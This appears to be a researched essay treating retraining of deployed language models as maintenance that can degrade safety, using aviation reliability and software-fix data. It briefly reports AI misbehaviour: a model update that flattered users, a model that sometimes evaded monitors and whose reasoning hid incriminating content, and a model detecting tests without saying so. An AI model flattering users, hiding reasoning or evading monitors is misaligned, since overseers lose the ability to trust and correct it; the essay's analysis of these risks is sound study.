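# Retraining deployed AI models as maintenance that can degrade safety

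## What it would mean for retraining to be harmful maintenance

A maintenance-induced failure is one caused by servicing or repair. For example, a mechanic might open a sound engine for inspection and refit a seal badly, causing a leak. Engineers developed reliability-centred maintenance partly to address this problem. It permits a servicing task only if someone can show that the task reduces failures or their consequences.

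The companies that run large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, keep changing them after release. They train the models further, rewrite their standing instructions, adjust the filters around them and replace one version with another. Any such change that alters how a deployed system behaves is an update. Most updates aim to make the product more useful, and many aim to make it safer. But researchers have found that further training can weaken a model's safety behaviour (what it does where harm is possible), even when the training data contain nothing harmful. They disagree about how general the effect is and what causes it, partly because people use the same few words for quite different operations.

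### How a chat model acquires its safety behaviour

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn text into a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Developers set the weights in stages. In the first, pretraining, the model predicts the next token across a vast collection of documents, and after each batch the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the report on training and testing published with the release of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, describes that model's training data as a mix of public web text, public and private datasets, and text from other models.

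A pretrained model only continues text. Given a question about poisons, it may produce an answer, a list of further questions or a forum quarrel, since its training documents contain all of these. Post-training turns it into an assistant, and one method is supervised fine-tuning. Fine-tuning means further training an already trained model on a smaller set of data. In the supervised form, each prompt x comes with a desired answer y, and the model is trained to lower −log p(y | x), where p is the probability it gives to that answer. This quantity is zero if the model is certain to produce y and grows without limit as p approaches zero.

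In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and training raises the probability of the ones that rated well. The scores may come from people, from a second model trained to predict what people prefer, or from an automatic check. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, used direct preference optimization, a simpler related method that needs no separate scoring model and trains on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better.

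*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) describes how providers usually post-train a model before release so that it refuses harmful requests. These refusals depend on the same weights as the model's grammar and arithmetic, so any later training, whatever its purpose, changes weights that the model's safety behaviour depends on.

Refusal means that the model declines to give the help a user asked for. Researchers usually measure failures to refuse with the attack success rate, which is the share of adversarial prompts that draw a harmful answer. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, write it as (1/K) Σ S(f(hᵢ)), where h₁ to h_K are the harmful prompts, f(hᵢ) is the model's response to one of them, and S is 1 for an unsafe response and 0 for a safe one. The rate depends heavily on how S is assigned, and the paper uses two methods. The first is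 a keyword test that counts a response as safe if it contains a stock phrase of refusal, so it would pass an answer that opens with an apology and then supplies the instructions. In the second, GPT-4 grades each response on a five-point scale, and only the worst grade counts as unsafe.

Refusal is also a narrow notion of safety. Plaut gives the example of a user who asks an AI agent (a model that can operate tools by itself) to dispatch firefighters to a burning building, where refusing could be one of the least safe responses available. In another example, a user asks for help freeing disk space, and the safe response is to avoid deleting important files. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows that the testing of a current model extends far beyond refusal. The tests check whether the model obeys restrictions, deceives users about code, makes up facts, and resists instructions that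 attackers hide in the material an agent reads, and whether a monitor can follow its reasoning. A regression is anything that worked before a change and works worse after it, so a safety regression could be a lost refusal or a new habit of deleting files without asking.

### Which changes resemble repair

Suppose a software company fine-tunes a model on its own support tickets. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, call fine-tuning the dominant way of deploying language models, and most of the experimental literature on lost safety concerns this case. Its purpose is closer to converting a van into a refrigerated truck than to repairing one, since nothing was broken. Its method is very like an overhaul, because someone other than the manufacturer opens up a working machine and alters its insides. European regulators have had to decide when the company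 making such changes takes on the manufacturer's duties, and the Commission's guidelines use a threshold of one third of the computation used in the original training. Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi (2026), in *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance*, relay the objection that some techniques change behaviour substantially with almost no computation and would fall below any such threshold.

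Retraining is any new round of training meant to replace or improve a model already in use. It most resembles ordinary maintenance when a developer retrains the model behind its own product. Afdideh and colleagues list triggers for retraining that are much like those for servicing a machine: a scheduled interval, a measured fall in performance, a change in the incoming data, a change in an upstream component, or a manager's decision. One example of a developer retraining its own model is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 because the model had begun to flatter its users.

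Other updates leave the weights alone. A developer can edit the system prompt (the standing instruction that precedes every conversation), adjust the classifiers that screen requests and answers, or change the routing that decides which model handles a request. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) calls these system-layer changes. It distinguishes them from model-layer changes, which alter the weights, and from surface-layer differences between a company's chatbot and the interface it sells to programmers. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's two configurations of June 2026, have the same weights, but classifiers block Fable 5 from high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. The same model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than its predecessors did. Anthropic reports that changes to the system prompt on claude.ai largely fixed this, and that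 it is working on a remedy in training for future releases. The prompt changes were plainly meant as a repair, but they left the weights untouched, so the developer can reverse them and have exactly the old model.

Replacing a model with a successor, a newer release in the same product family, is like buying a new machine rather than servicing the old one. The two models may share little training. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 to follow GPT-5.6 Sol, it changed even the composition of the pretraining data, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). If a successor is less safe than the model it replaces, customers are worse off, but maintenance did not cause the decline. Evidence about successors therefore bears on whether customers end up with safer systems, but only indirectly on whether retraining an existing model damages it.

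These distinctions are hard to apply from outside the provider. A provider may offer a snapshot, which is a fixed version of a model, or an alias, which is a name it can point at different snapshots over time. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, kept the name "deepseek-chat" while the model behind it went through ten documented releases in nineteen months, which Abraham and Bucknall found from the release notes DeepSeek published. A program that called that name received whichever model DeepSeek had put there, whether it was an overhaul of the old model or a new one, with no change to the program's own code. When a provider does not publicly tie a change to a named version and a date, the change is a silent update, and a customer who notices odd behaviour afterwards may be unable to tell whether the weights, the prompt or the filter has changed.

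### Three claims that need different evidence

"Updates make models less safe" can mean at least three things:

- *The average claim:* updates lower safety on average.
- *The new-fault claim:* updates raise the risk of a new fault, even if average safety improves.
- *The blind-spot claim:* updates cause faults that the usual tests miss.

The claim that retraining degrades safety on average is the simplest to test. An investigator runs the same safety tests before and after each of many updates and compares the average scores. The hard part is choosing which updates to include. A sample of hobbyists' fine-tuned models and a sample of OpenAI's releases could give opposite answers, and each could be correct for the kind of update sampled.

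An average score can't test the claim that retraining introduced new faults, because gains on some prompts can hide losses on others. The investigator has to compare the versions case by case and count the negative flips, which are test cases that the old version passed and the new one fails. In *Beyond Average Safety*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) compare the versions on each safety prompt by taking −log p of the desired safe answer under the new model and subtracting the same quantity under the old. A positive difference means that the update made the safe answer less probable.

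Suppose an update improves ninety-five of a hundred prompts by 0.1 each and worsens the other five by 1.2 each. The average would improve by 0.035, but on the five worsened prompts the probability of the safe answer would fall to less than a third of what it was. Entesari and Fazlyab prove more generally that, when degradations are zero or more, a limit μ on the average still allows a fraction α of prompts to exceed a larger threshold τ, as long as α times τ is less than μ. They therefore limit the fraction directly, and in their main experiments they aim for at most 5% of safety examples to degrade by more than 0.1.

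Before-and-after scores cannot establish the blind-spot claim, because it concerns what those scores leave out. Evidence for it has to come from incidents after release, tests devised later, or probing by outsiders. Plaut found a hint that the gaps are wide when he ran 19 open-weight models through ToolEmu, a set of 144 simulated tasks for agents. All of them scored poorly on safety, including four that he selected for further training and that had already been through their developers' safety training. The models tended to act at the first opportunity when they should have gathered information. These results are evidence about what safety training in chat fails to reach, but not about the effects of updates, because Plaut had no earlier versions to compare.

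The problem is worse if a model can detect when it is being tested. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 does so at significant rates and does not always verbalize it.

### Four answers

Springer and colleagues at Princeton argue that fine-tuning degrades alignment (a model's conformity to what its developers intended) by default. They say alignment depends on a small number of sensitive directions in the model's weights. Training on an unrelated task may start out clear of those directions, but the curvature of the problem bends the path of training back into them. They conclude that careful data selection does not remove the danger, and that fragility "is not a bug to be patched". Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) start from a similar premise in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*. They cite an empirical observation that fine-tuning for capability "inevitably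 compromises safety", and try to calculate the limits of the trade-off. Both works are about fine-tuning, and neither claims that every new release of a commercial product is less safe than the last.

Kim and colleagues dispute that fine-tuning inevitably degrades safety. They blame poor training choices, such as too high a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) or too few examples for each adjustment. With better settings and only harmless training data, they cut the attack success rate after fine-tuning from 16% to about 5%, and the model stayed as useful as before. Averaging the weights over the course of training lowered the rate to about 3%. On this view, most of the harm comes from doing the maintenance badly and can be avoided. Entesari and Fazlyab also treat the harm as an engineering problem, but they propose adding a safeguard to training that corrects any step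 that risks pushing too many safety prompts past the limit. Plaut offers some support from a different setting. He trained models to act safely as agents, then trained them again for helpfulness alone. He expected the safety gain to collapse, but 84% of it survived. He presents this result as a new line of analysis rather than a contradiction of the work on chat.

Developers tend to say that updates improve safety on balance. OpenAI calls GPT-6 Astra a significant step forward in alignment. In a simulation built on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. It also resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's refusals) significantly better, and the company re-runs old jailbreaks as regression tests to check that earlier fixes still work. OpenAI does not report progress on every measure. Astra's written reasoning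 is less likely to contain incriminating information, and under adversarial testing the model could sometimes evade the company's monitors. Anthropic is more reserved about Mythos 5, which it rates as roughly level with Claude Opus 4.8 on alignment, slightly behind Mythos Preview, and ahead of all other earlier Claude models. These assessments compare a model with its successor, which is like comparing an old machine with a new one.

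The last answer is that the comparison with maintenance is misleading, because weights do not wear out. A pump's bearings lose metal as it runs, and it will eventually fail if left alone, so its owner must accept some risk from servicing it. A model's developer can copy the weights perfectly, test an altered copy while the original stays in service, and restore the original if the alteration goes wrong, which a fleet engineer cannot do with a turbine. But the world around the model does change. Afdideh and colleagues attribute the decline of deployed models to a growing difference between current data and training data, including a drift in safety and cultural standards that leaves a fixed model behind. They regard retraining as a necessary control against this drift, so it has much the same role as scheduled servicing has for a machine. How much the objection weakens the comparison depends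 on whether servicing does its damage through wear or by disturbing something that worked.

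## Field records from machines: when servicing causes failures

Airlines keep detailed records of when equipment fails and how long it had run since its last overhaul. These records suggest that servicing can do harm even where there is little wear to correct. Airlines traditionally overhauled equipment at fixed ages because they assumed that parts wear out and that frequent overhauls therefore protect against failure. In 1961 a joint task force of the airlines and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reported that reliability and the control of overhaul times were "not necessarily directly associated topics", as *U.S. Navy Analysis of Submarine Maintenance Data* recounts. In 1974 the US Department of Defense commissioned United Airlines to describe how the industry planned its maintenance. The resulting report, *Reliability-Centered Maintenance* (Nowlan and Heap, 1978), is the founding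 text of the approach of that name.

### Six curves of failure against age

Stanley Nowlan directed maintenance analysis at United, and Howard Heap managed its maintenance programme planning. They used curves that United's analysts had made, while lengthening the intervals between overhauls, to find out whether older equipment failed more often. Reliable's *The Six Failure Patterns*, a guide for maintenance staff, explains that each curve plots the conditional probability of failure, which is the chance that an item fails in the next interval given that it has survived so far. If F(t) is the share of items that have failed by age t, the conditional probability for an interval of length d is [F(t + d) − F(t)] / [1 − F(t)]. Suppose 100 of 1,000 pumps fail in their first year and 90 of the remaining 900 fail in their second. Fewer pumps failed in the second year, but the conditional probability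 was 10% in both years, so age made no difference to the risk.

The curves fell into six shapes. A table in WBDG, an online guide to designing and maintaining buildings, shows the percentage of items on each curve in United's study and two others, one from Sweden and one of US Navy ships.

| Curve | Chance of failure as the item ages | United, 1968 | Sweden, 1973 | US Navy, early 1980s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
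| A | High at first, then low, then rising steeply (the "bathtub") | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| B | Flat or rising slowly, then rising steeply | 2 | 1 | 17 |
| C | Rising gradually, with no clear wear-out age | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| D | Low at first, then rising quickly to a constant level | 7 | 11 | 6 |
| E | Constant | 14 | 15 | 42 |
| F | High at first, then constant or rising very slowly | 68 | 66 | 29 |

These percentages count types of item, so an item that fails every month counts the same as one that fails once in ten years. At one point WBDG mistakenly describes them as shares of all failures.

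At United, 89% of items had no age at which they began to wear out (curves D, E and F), so replacing them at a fixed age could not make them more reliable. If a part is as likely to fail in its fifth year as in its second, replacing it after four years swaps a working part for one that is no less likely to fail. Only 6% of items showed pronounced wear-out, and for these an age limit could help. Even parts that do wear out can be hard to replace on schedule. WBDG describes a test in which thirty identical ball bearings ran until they failed, and their lives varied so widely that no single replacement age would have suited them all.

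Nowlan and Heap wrote that in many cases a scheduled overhaul makes a stable system fail more often by giving it "a high infant mortality rate". Infant mortality is a higher chance of failure when an item is new, newly installed or newly overhauled. AIN (2026), an aviation trade publication, quotes the passage in an article on excessive maintenance.

Airlines cut back on scheduled overhauls. The original maintenance programme for the Douglas DC-8 required them for 339 items, while the programme for the larger DC-10 required them for seven, none of them engines. Mike Busch gives these figures in his AVweb column *The Savvy Aviator #47*, and he argues for less maintenance on private aircraft as well. The comparison is loose because the DC-10 was also a newer design. But if scheduled overhauls had been preventing failures, dropping hundreds of them should have caused a noticeable rise in failures,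 and Busch reports that reliability improved in most cases.

The United figures do not establish how every machine fails, and sources disagree about piston engines. According to Reliable, Nowlan and Heap considered curve B, with its late wear-out, characteristic of these engines. Busch believes they follow curve F. AIN reports his finding, based on accident reports from 2001 to 2005, that they fail with "disturbing frequency" in their first few hundred hours after manufacture, rebuild or overhaul. Accident reports alone cannot establish which curve fits, because they do not show how many engines were flying at each age. Engine manufacturers have kept their recommended overhaul intervals, and South Africa now requires owners to follow them.

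### What early failures can and cannot prove

Curves A and F both start high, and together they cover 72% of United's items. AVweb concludes that for such items scheduled overhaul or replacement "will almost certainly increase overall failure rates". The curves count age from manufacture as well as from overhaul or repair, so they do not support the common inference that mechanics break things. A pump that leaves the factory with a bad weld will fail early even if nobody has serviced it. After an overhaul, an early failure can come from a manufacturing defect in a new part or from a mechanic refitting an old seal badly, and a record of only ages and failures does not show which.

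An overhaul can cause more failures even when the mechanic makes no mistake. Suppose an item has 0.3 expected failures in its first 100 hours and 0.1 in every 100 hours after that, and that a quick fix after each failure does not change the risk. Over 1,000 hours, the item has 1.2 expected failures. An overhaul at 500 hours that resets its risk to that of a new item raises the total to 1.4. The cause of the extra failures hardly matters when deciding whether to schedule the overhaul, but it matters a great deal when trying to prevent them, because bad parts require better testing at the factory and bad workmanship requires better procedures or less interference.

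Retrained models raise a similar problem. A model that behaves worse after training on agentic tasks may be misusing an ability it gained from the training, or it may have lost a restraint. Only the lost restraint resembles a mechanic damaging a working part.

The Navy figures show how much infant mortality depends on when the records begin. Only 32% of the Navy's items started with a high failure rate, less than half of United's share. *U.S. Navy Analysis of Submarine Maintenance Data* attributes this to the Navy testing equipment thoroughly and running it in before putting it into service. If so, the weak parts still failed, but before the records began. The analysis also attributes the Navy's larger share of items with clear wear-out (20%) partly to corrosion at sea.

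The Navy's planning office for submarine maintenance began drawing its own curves of failure against age in 1998. Its engineers defined a population of components, such as every trim pump in a class of submarine, and searched the repair records for failures, reading each record to decide whether the component had really stopped doing its job. They measured a component's age at failure from its last renewal or, if it had never been renewed, from the end of the submarine's trial period. They then calculated the percentage of the population that failed in each interval of age, usually a year.

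After three years of this work, the engineers reported that in most cases overhaul time had no relationship to reliability. The records missed some failures, but the engineers argued that these should be spread evenly across ages, so their absence would lower the whole curve without changing its shape. The result is good evidence against routine overhaul by age, but much weaker evidence that overhaul causes failures, since the curve would also be flat if overhauls made no difference.

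### Failures that follow an inspection

Inspections offer a cleaner test, because an inspection can leave most of the old parts in place. In the best-known case, from July 1943, two British squadrons at Ballykelly in Northern Ireland had about 40 Liberator aircraft between them, but only about 20 could fly at any one time. A group of scientists that included the geneticist C. H. Waddington studied the problem. According to *The Waddington Effect, C4U-Compliance, and Subsequent Impact on Force Readiness* (Ignizio, 2010), people had assumed that more preventive maintenance would keep more aircraft flying.

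Waddington's group counted unscheduled repairs in each ten hours of flying after an inspection. The count jumped just after the inspection, then declined and settled at about six around the time the next inspection was due. If the aircraft had been wearing out between inspections, repairs should have become more frequent towards the end of the cycle, but Waddington found no sign of this after 40 to 50 hours. He concluded that inspection was "doing positive harm by disturbing a relatively satisfactory state of affairs".

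This is better evidence than a high start on one of United's curves, because the aircraft were already in service and the rise followed each inspection. Waddington's claim that disturbance was the only possible explanation is too strong, because mechanics also replaced some components as a result of the inspections, and the new components could have caused part of the rise.

Ignizio reports that the effective size of the fleet grew by more than 60% after the air force adopted the group's recommendations. These covered staffing, the choice of components to service and clearer written instructions as well as inspection. Aircraft that spend less time in the hangar are also available more often, whatever their failure rate. The figure therefore doesn't isolate the harm done by excessive inspection, though retellings sometimes treat it that way. Ignizio variously assigns the aircraft to Bomber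 Command and Coastal Command. The Air Ministry's *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963) lists planned maintenance among the work for Coastal Command.

Scarpazza and Hutter (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Accidents and Serious Incidents Due to Maintenance*, looked for a similar effect in general aviation, which is mostly private flying. They point out that mechanics have to take healthy systems apart to confirm they are healthy, and can damage them during reassembly. The US National Transportation Safety Board's records for 2008 to 2024 gave the flying hours since the last inspection for 5,696 accidents and serious incidents involving general aviation airplanes.

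A simple count of these events would mislead because most private aircraft fly few hours between annual inspections, so much of their flying, and therefore many of their accidents, occur soon after an inspection. The board keeps no record of uneventful flights, so Scarpazza and Hutter could not divide accidents by hours flown. Instead, they compared the 983 events that investigators attributed to the aircraft alone with the 579 attributed to human error alone. This comparison assumes that people make mistakes at the same rate regardless of how recently the aircraft was inspected.

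By this measure, the risk of a mechanical event was 33.8% above its baseline in the first hour after an inspection and 30% above in the second, and it reached the baseline after 31 hours. The absolute increase is small. For single-engine aircraft, the rate in the first hour was about 11.5 events per million flying hours, against a baseline of 8.6. The risk kept falling until 188 hours, when it was little more than half the baseline, then rose above the baseline again at 327 hours. Few private aircraft fly that long between inspections, so the last part of the curve is uncertain, but the rise would be expected if going without inspection also carries a risk.

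The assumption about human error could be wrong. If owners fly more carefully just after maintenance and so make fewer mistakes, the method will overstate the mechanical risk. The method also cannot separate the early failure of a new part from a mechanic's slip. More seriously, Scarpazza and Hutter left out 3,719 events in which investigators had found both mechanical and human causes. If investigators recorded a mechanic's mistake as a human cause, the sample omits the clearest cases of maintenance error.

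Official counts avoid this difficulty because they start from what investigators found. *General aviation maintenance-related accidents* (Goldman, Fiedler and King, 2002), written for the FAA, covers 1,503 reports of general aviation accidents between 1988 and 1997 in which maintenance was a cause or factor. These made up 7.05% of all general aviation accidents in that period, which Goldman and colleagues considered conservative because other relevant reports probably carried no maintenance code. In *Causes and Trends in Maintenance-Related Accidents*, Boyd and Stolzer studied single-engine piston aircraft from 1989 to 2013. They found 4.3 maintenance-related accidents per million flight hours in the first five years and no change in that rate by the most recent period.

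The FAA's *Engine Maintenance and Performance Monitoring* gives a much higher figure, with engine maintenance errors contributing to 35 of 70 randomly selected accidents between 2001 and 2010. The figure comes from a discussion of engine-failure accidents, where engine maintenance matters more than it does across all accidents. None of these counts measures the net effect of maintenance. An accident can be maintenance-related because a mechanic neglected a task or did it badly, and no database lists the accidents that good maintenance prevented.

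### How good is a repair?

Reliability engineers grade repairs by the condition in which they leave an item. A repair may leave the item "as good as new". It may also leave it "as bad as old", meaning it runs again but is just as likely to fail as it was right before it broke. Most repairs probably fall in between, and some leave the item more likely to fail than it was before it broke.

*The Predictability of Aircraft Failures with Age* (2003) supports the intermediate case, describing repair as "typically variable and incomplete". The study analyzed three years of unscheduled landings by one large carrier's Boeing 737s, using a Poisson regression, a standard model for counts of events, in which the rate depended on age and periodic maintenance. Failures followed a clear age pattern, and repair improved the aircraft's condition at a rate that depended on the carrier. So an aircraft as a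 whole can age even though most of its components show no wear-out, and maintenance can slow the decline.

In the late 1980s the mathematician Masaaki Kijima proposed a formula that covers every grade of repair. He gave each item a virtual age, V, which is the age of a never-repaired item with the same risk of failure. After the nth repair,

V_n = V_(n−1) + qX_n,

where X_n is the running time since the last repair and q measures how good the repair was. A new item has V_0 = 0. If q is 0, the repair removes all the ageing since the last one, and the item is as good as new. If q is 1, the repair removes none of it, and the item is as bad as old. Values in between describe partial repair. If q is above 1, the item comes back older than it would have been if the mechanic had merely got it running again.

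Suppose an item's failure rate at virtual age v is h(v) = 2v, and the item runs for one interval of length 1 before its first repair. Its failure rate is 2 just before the repair. Just afterwards its virtual age is q and its failure rate is 2q, which is 0 after a perfect repair (q = 0), 2 after a repair that changes nothing (q = 1) and 3 after a harmful one (q = 1.5). Between ages q and q + 1, the failure rate adds up to (q + 1)² − q², or 2q + 1, so the chance of surviving another interval of length 1 is e^−(2q + 1). That is about 37% after the perfect repair, 5% after the repair that changes nothing, and under 2% after the harmful one.

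This works only because the failure rate in the example rises with age. If the rate is constant, as on curve E, every value of q gives the same risk, so the formula can't represent a botched repair. If the rate falls with age, as it does early on curve F, making the item "as good as new" returns it to its most dangerous period. To describe a mechanic's mistake on such an item, an analyst has to add a jump in the failure rate that doesn't depend on age.

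A jump also better describes what retraining might do to a model. Kijima's formula makes the damage from a bad repair proportional to the time since the previous repair, but there is no obvious reason why fine-tuning should harm a model that has been in service for a year more than an identical copy released yesterday.

### When reliability-centred maintenance allows a task

Reliability-centred maintenance starts from what happens if an item fails. AVweb lists four possible consequences: someone is killed or injured, the aircraft can't fly, the failure goes unnoticed and makes a later one worse, or the owner faces a repair bill. If a repair bill is the only consequence, the usual advice is to let the item run until it breaks. For more serious failures, engineers look for a task that prevents the failure. The task must be applicable, meaning that it addresses the way the item actually fails,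 and effective, which WBDG defines as reducing the probability of failure at a justifiable cost.

Monitoring an item's condition comes first. Many items show signs of trouble before they fail, such as a bearing that begins to vibrate, so mechanics can intervene when they see those signs instead of at a fixed age. To catch the signs in time, mechanics can follow AVweb's suggestion to check at intervals of about half the warning period. For a fault that usually becomes detectable 100 hours before failure, they would check every 50 hours.

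If no useful warning exists, engineers consider overhauling or replacing the item at a fixed age. The submarine planners allow this only if the failure is related to age, becomes more likely at an identifiable age, and a large proportion of items survive until then. According to Reliable, Nowlan and Heap also required that the overhaul be able to restore the item's original resistance to failure. If no maintenance task qualifies, the options in WBDG's decision tree are to redesign the system, install a backup or accept the risk.

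Hidden failures are faults in protective or standby devices that show only when someone needs the device, such as a dead backup alternator. Because there are no earlier signs of trouble, engineers schedule a failure-finding task, which means switching the device on to see whether it works. Suppose a backup fails at random about once in ten years and its owner tests it once a year. A failure will go unnoticed for six months on average, so the backup will be dead about 5% of the time. Testing twice as often would halve that figure, provided the tests did no damage.

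AIN describes a case in which servicing may have caused such a fault. After a maintenance visit, the crew of a Gulfstream G200 inspected the aircraft carefully, found nothing abnormal and took off in icing conditions. Soon afterwards, they received warnings about the heaters that keep ice out of the airspeed sensors. The airspeed readings then failed one after another, and the crew landed without trusting any of them. On the ground, they found that the circuit breakers for both heaters had tripped. Neither pilot blamed the maintenance shop, though AIN suggests it may have forgotten to reset the breakers. On a warm, dry day, the same fault might not have affected the readings.

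A model's refusals are protective in the same way. A company that fine-tunes a model on its support tickets will soon notice if the model starts getting product names wrong, but it may go months without receiving a request that would reveal that the model no longer refuses what it used to. Under reliability-centred maintenance, the company would test refusals after every update, even if the model does its ordinary work well.

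### How far the comparison extends to models

Servicing can damage equipment that does not wear out. Most of United's equipment had no wear-out age, and overhauling it by age could not improve it and sometimes made it worse. Model weights do not wear out either, but retraining can still disturb something that already works, such as a model's refusals.

Frozen weights do not deteriorate on their own. WBDG explains that a mechanical item fails when the stress on it exceeds its resistance. A frozen model's resistance stays the same however many questions it answers, unlike a pump's, which gradually falls with use. But the stress on the model can grow. Attackers keep looking for prompts that defeat its refusals, and they share the ones that work. A prompt that someone discovers in December would have worked in January too, before anyone knew about it. Customers also connect the model to new tools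 and give it jobs that its developer never tested. A frozen model can therefore become more dangerous to operate without changing, and a developer who leaves it alone accepts that risk.

A simple calculation can compare the harm from waiting to retrain with the harm from retraining. Suppose a model gives r harmful answers per million conversations at release, and newly discovered attacks add c more each month. Retraining after T months makes the model resist all the accumulated attacks, but it also weakens something else and adds d harmful answers per million. The rate changes from r + cT to r + d, so the update helps only if cT is greater than d. With c = 2 and d = 6, retraining after one month would add four harmful answers per million, and retraining after six months would remove six. These numbers are invented, and how quickly attack success rises against a fixed model has to be measured.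 But the calculation gives a reason to retrain less often when each round does more damage, and to look for a remedy with a smaller d. A filter that blocks the new attacks may be such a remedy, because it leaves the weights unchanged.

Retraining can also improve a system beyond its original design, which maintenance cannot do. *Aircraft Maintenance Engineering developing Aircraft Maintenance Programme*, a thesis on airline practice, starts from the principle that maintenance can return a system to the reliability of its original design but never improve on it, and adds that maintenance can degrade that reliability. A developer, by contrast, can train a model to refuse requests that it never refused before. If retraining could at best restore a model to its condition at release, a developer would need a strong reason to attempt it. In aviation, training a model to make new refusals would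 count as redesign, which reliability-centred maintenance recommends when no servicing task can deal with a dangerous failure.

Mistakes also differ in scale. A mechanic who forgets a circuit breaker endangers one aircraft, and investigators can compare it with the rest of the fleet. When a provider replaces the model behind an alias, any fault reaches every customer using that alias at the same time. The provider can limit the damage by releasing the new version to a few users first, but it has no fleet of independently maintained models from which to draw curves like United's. Ordinary software is closer to a model than an aircraft is, because its code does not wear, attackers keep finding flaws in it, and a faulty patch can reach every user.

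## Field records from software: when fixes introduce faults

Unlike a pump, software does not wear out, so when a program breaks just after a patch, engineers can rule out age as the cause. Software engineers have spent decades counting how often their fixes cause new faults.

### Recalls that followed a change

The US Food and Drug Administration analyzed 3,140 medical device recalls between 1992 and 1998. It attributed 242 of them (7.7%) to software failures. In 192 of those (79%), a change made after the software was first produced and distributed had introduced the defect.

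The risk of making a change can't be calculated from this figure, because that risk is the number of harmful changes divided by the number of all changes, and nobody counted the changes that led to no recall. If manufacturers made 2,000 changes to device software in those years, the 192 harmful ones would be almost 10% of the total. If they made 200,000, the share would be about 0.1%. Both totals are invented, and the recall records are consistent with either.

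The count does not show that changes are riskier than first releases either. A device's software has only one first release but may go through dozens of changes, so changes have many more chances to go wrong. Testing before the first release also removes defects before the count begins, much as the US Navy removed weak parts by running in new equipment. The 192 recalls include any kind of change, so an unknown number came from new features rather than repairs. The count also leaves out recalls that a timely fix prevented.

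The FDA concluded from these figures that validation (gathering objective evidence that the software meets its users' needs) is a principal way to avoid such defects. Its design rules apply to every change in existing device software as well as to new products.

### How often a fix goes wrong

To estimate the risk per change, researchers need a record that includes the harmless changes. Version-control systems provide one by logging every change to a program's code. Purushothaman and Perry (2005) used such a log in *Toward understanding the rhetoric of small source code changes* to test an industry expert's claim that half of all one-line changes are wrong.

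Their earlier paper, *Towards Understanding Software Evolution*, describes the data. The log belonged to 5ESS, a telephone-switching system that Lucent Technologies and its predecessors developed over two decades. Purushothaman and Perry chose one subsystem with nearly two million lines of code. Over ten years, developers had handled 31,884 modification requests for it, which produced 72,258 file-change records. The researchers counted a change as faulty if a later bug fix altered the same lines.

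Fewer than 4% of one-line changes were faulty by this test. Inserting a line was safer (about 2%) than modifying one (nearly 5%), and deleting up to ten lines caused no faults that Purushothaman and Perry could find. The risk grew with size, and changes of more than 500 lines had about an even chance of introducing at least one error. But small changes can still be disastrous. They cite a case in which changing a single character cost a company $1.6 billion.

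Purushothaman and Perry's most quoted result is that nearly 40% of the changes developers made to fix faults led to further faults. If that is right, fixing a bug was about ten times as risky as making a typical one-line change. However, their test can overcount or undercount these faults. It can wrongly count a change as faulty when a later fix to the same lines removes an older defect. Purushothaman and Perry dismissed this possibility after looking at some sample data. The test also misses any fault that a change causes elsewhere in the program, which they left for future work.

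The 40% may also not cover all fixes. It appears to be based only on changes whose lines were later altered again. If so, the denominator leaves out fixes that nobody touched afterwards, and the true share is lower. Purushothaman and Perry summarize an earlier study by Mockus and Weiss, which found that fixes were much less likely to fail than new development because they tend to be smaller. I would not put much weight on 40% as a general rate.

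In *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?*, Yin, Yuan and colleagues (2011) sampled fixes for bugs found after release in Linux, FreeBSD, OpenSolaris and a commercial operating system developed over twelve years. At least 14.8% to 24.4% of the sampled fixes were incorrect and had affected users. These figures are minimums because some incorrect fixes had presumably not been discovered. Fixes for concurrency bugs, which arise when parts of a program running at the same time interfere with each other, were incorrect 39% of the time.

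Yin and colleagues also found that the people who wrote and reviewed the incorrect fixes usually did not know the code well enough. In 27% of cases, the person who wrote the fix had never before touched the files involved. This suggests that much of the risk comes from who makes the repair and how, and that a better process could reduce it. Kim and colleagues similarly blame poor training settings for the loss of safety in fine-tuning.

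*Geriatric Issues of Aging Software*, by the software-quality specialist Capers Jones, gives a lower estimate: roughly 7% of repairs add a new defect, rising above 20% in very complex and badly structured programs. The programming blog post *Incorrect bug fixes* (2011) quotes these figures alongside the results from Yin and colleagues. The two estimates differ partly because Jones counts only repairs that add a new defect, while Yin and colleagues also count fixes that leave the old bug partly in place.

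*Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes in the Linux Kernel* (2025) traces incomplete security fixes to three common causes: developers misread the symptoms of a crash, overlooked similar code elsewhere, or made a new error while fixing the bug. Such fixes have become rarer, but they had an incubation period of two to seven months, so a week without trouble is little evidence that a patch is complete.

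A fix that introduces a fault needs another fix, which can introduce a fault of its own. *An Empirical Study of Regression Bug Chains in Linux*, by Xiao, Zheng and colleagues, examines sequences in which the repair of one regression accidentally introduces the next. If every fix has the same probability p of requiring another, the expected number of fixes for each original bug is 1 + p + p² + …, or 1/(1 − p). That is about 1.2 fixes when p is 15% and about 1.7 when p is 40%. At 40%, roughly one bug in six leads to a third fix. The sequence should eventually end for any p below 1, but users live with each new fault until someone repairs it.

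### Defects that hardly anyone meets

Whether a risky fix is worth making depends on how much trouble the original defect causes. In work published in 1984, Ed Adams of IBM studied when customers should install fixes for defects that had not yet caused them problems. Cobb and Mills (1990), in *Engineering Software Under Statistical Quality-Control*, report that he examined every failure report for nine of IBM's most widely used products over several years and traced each one to its origin.

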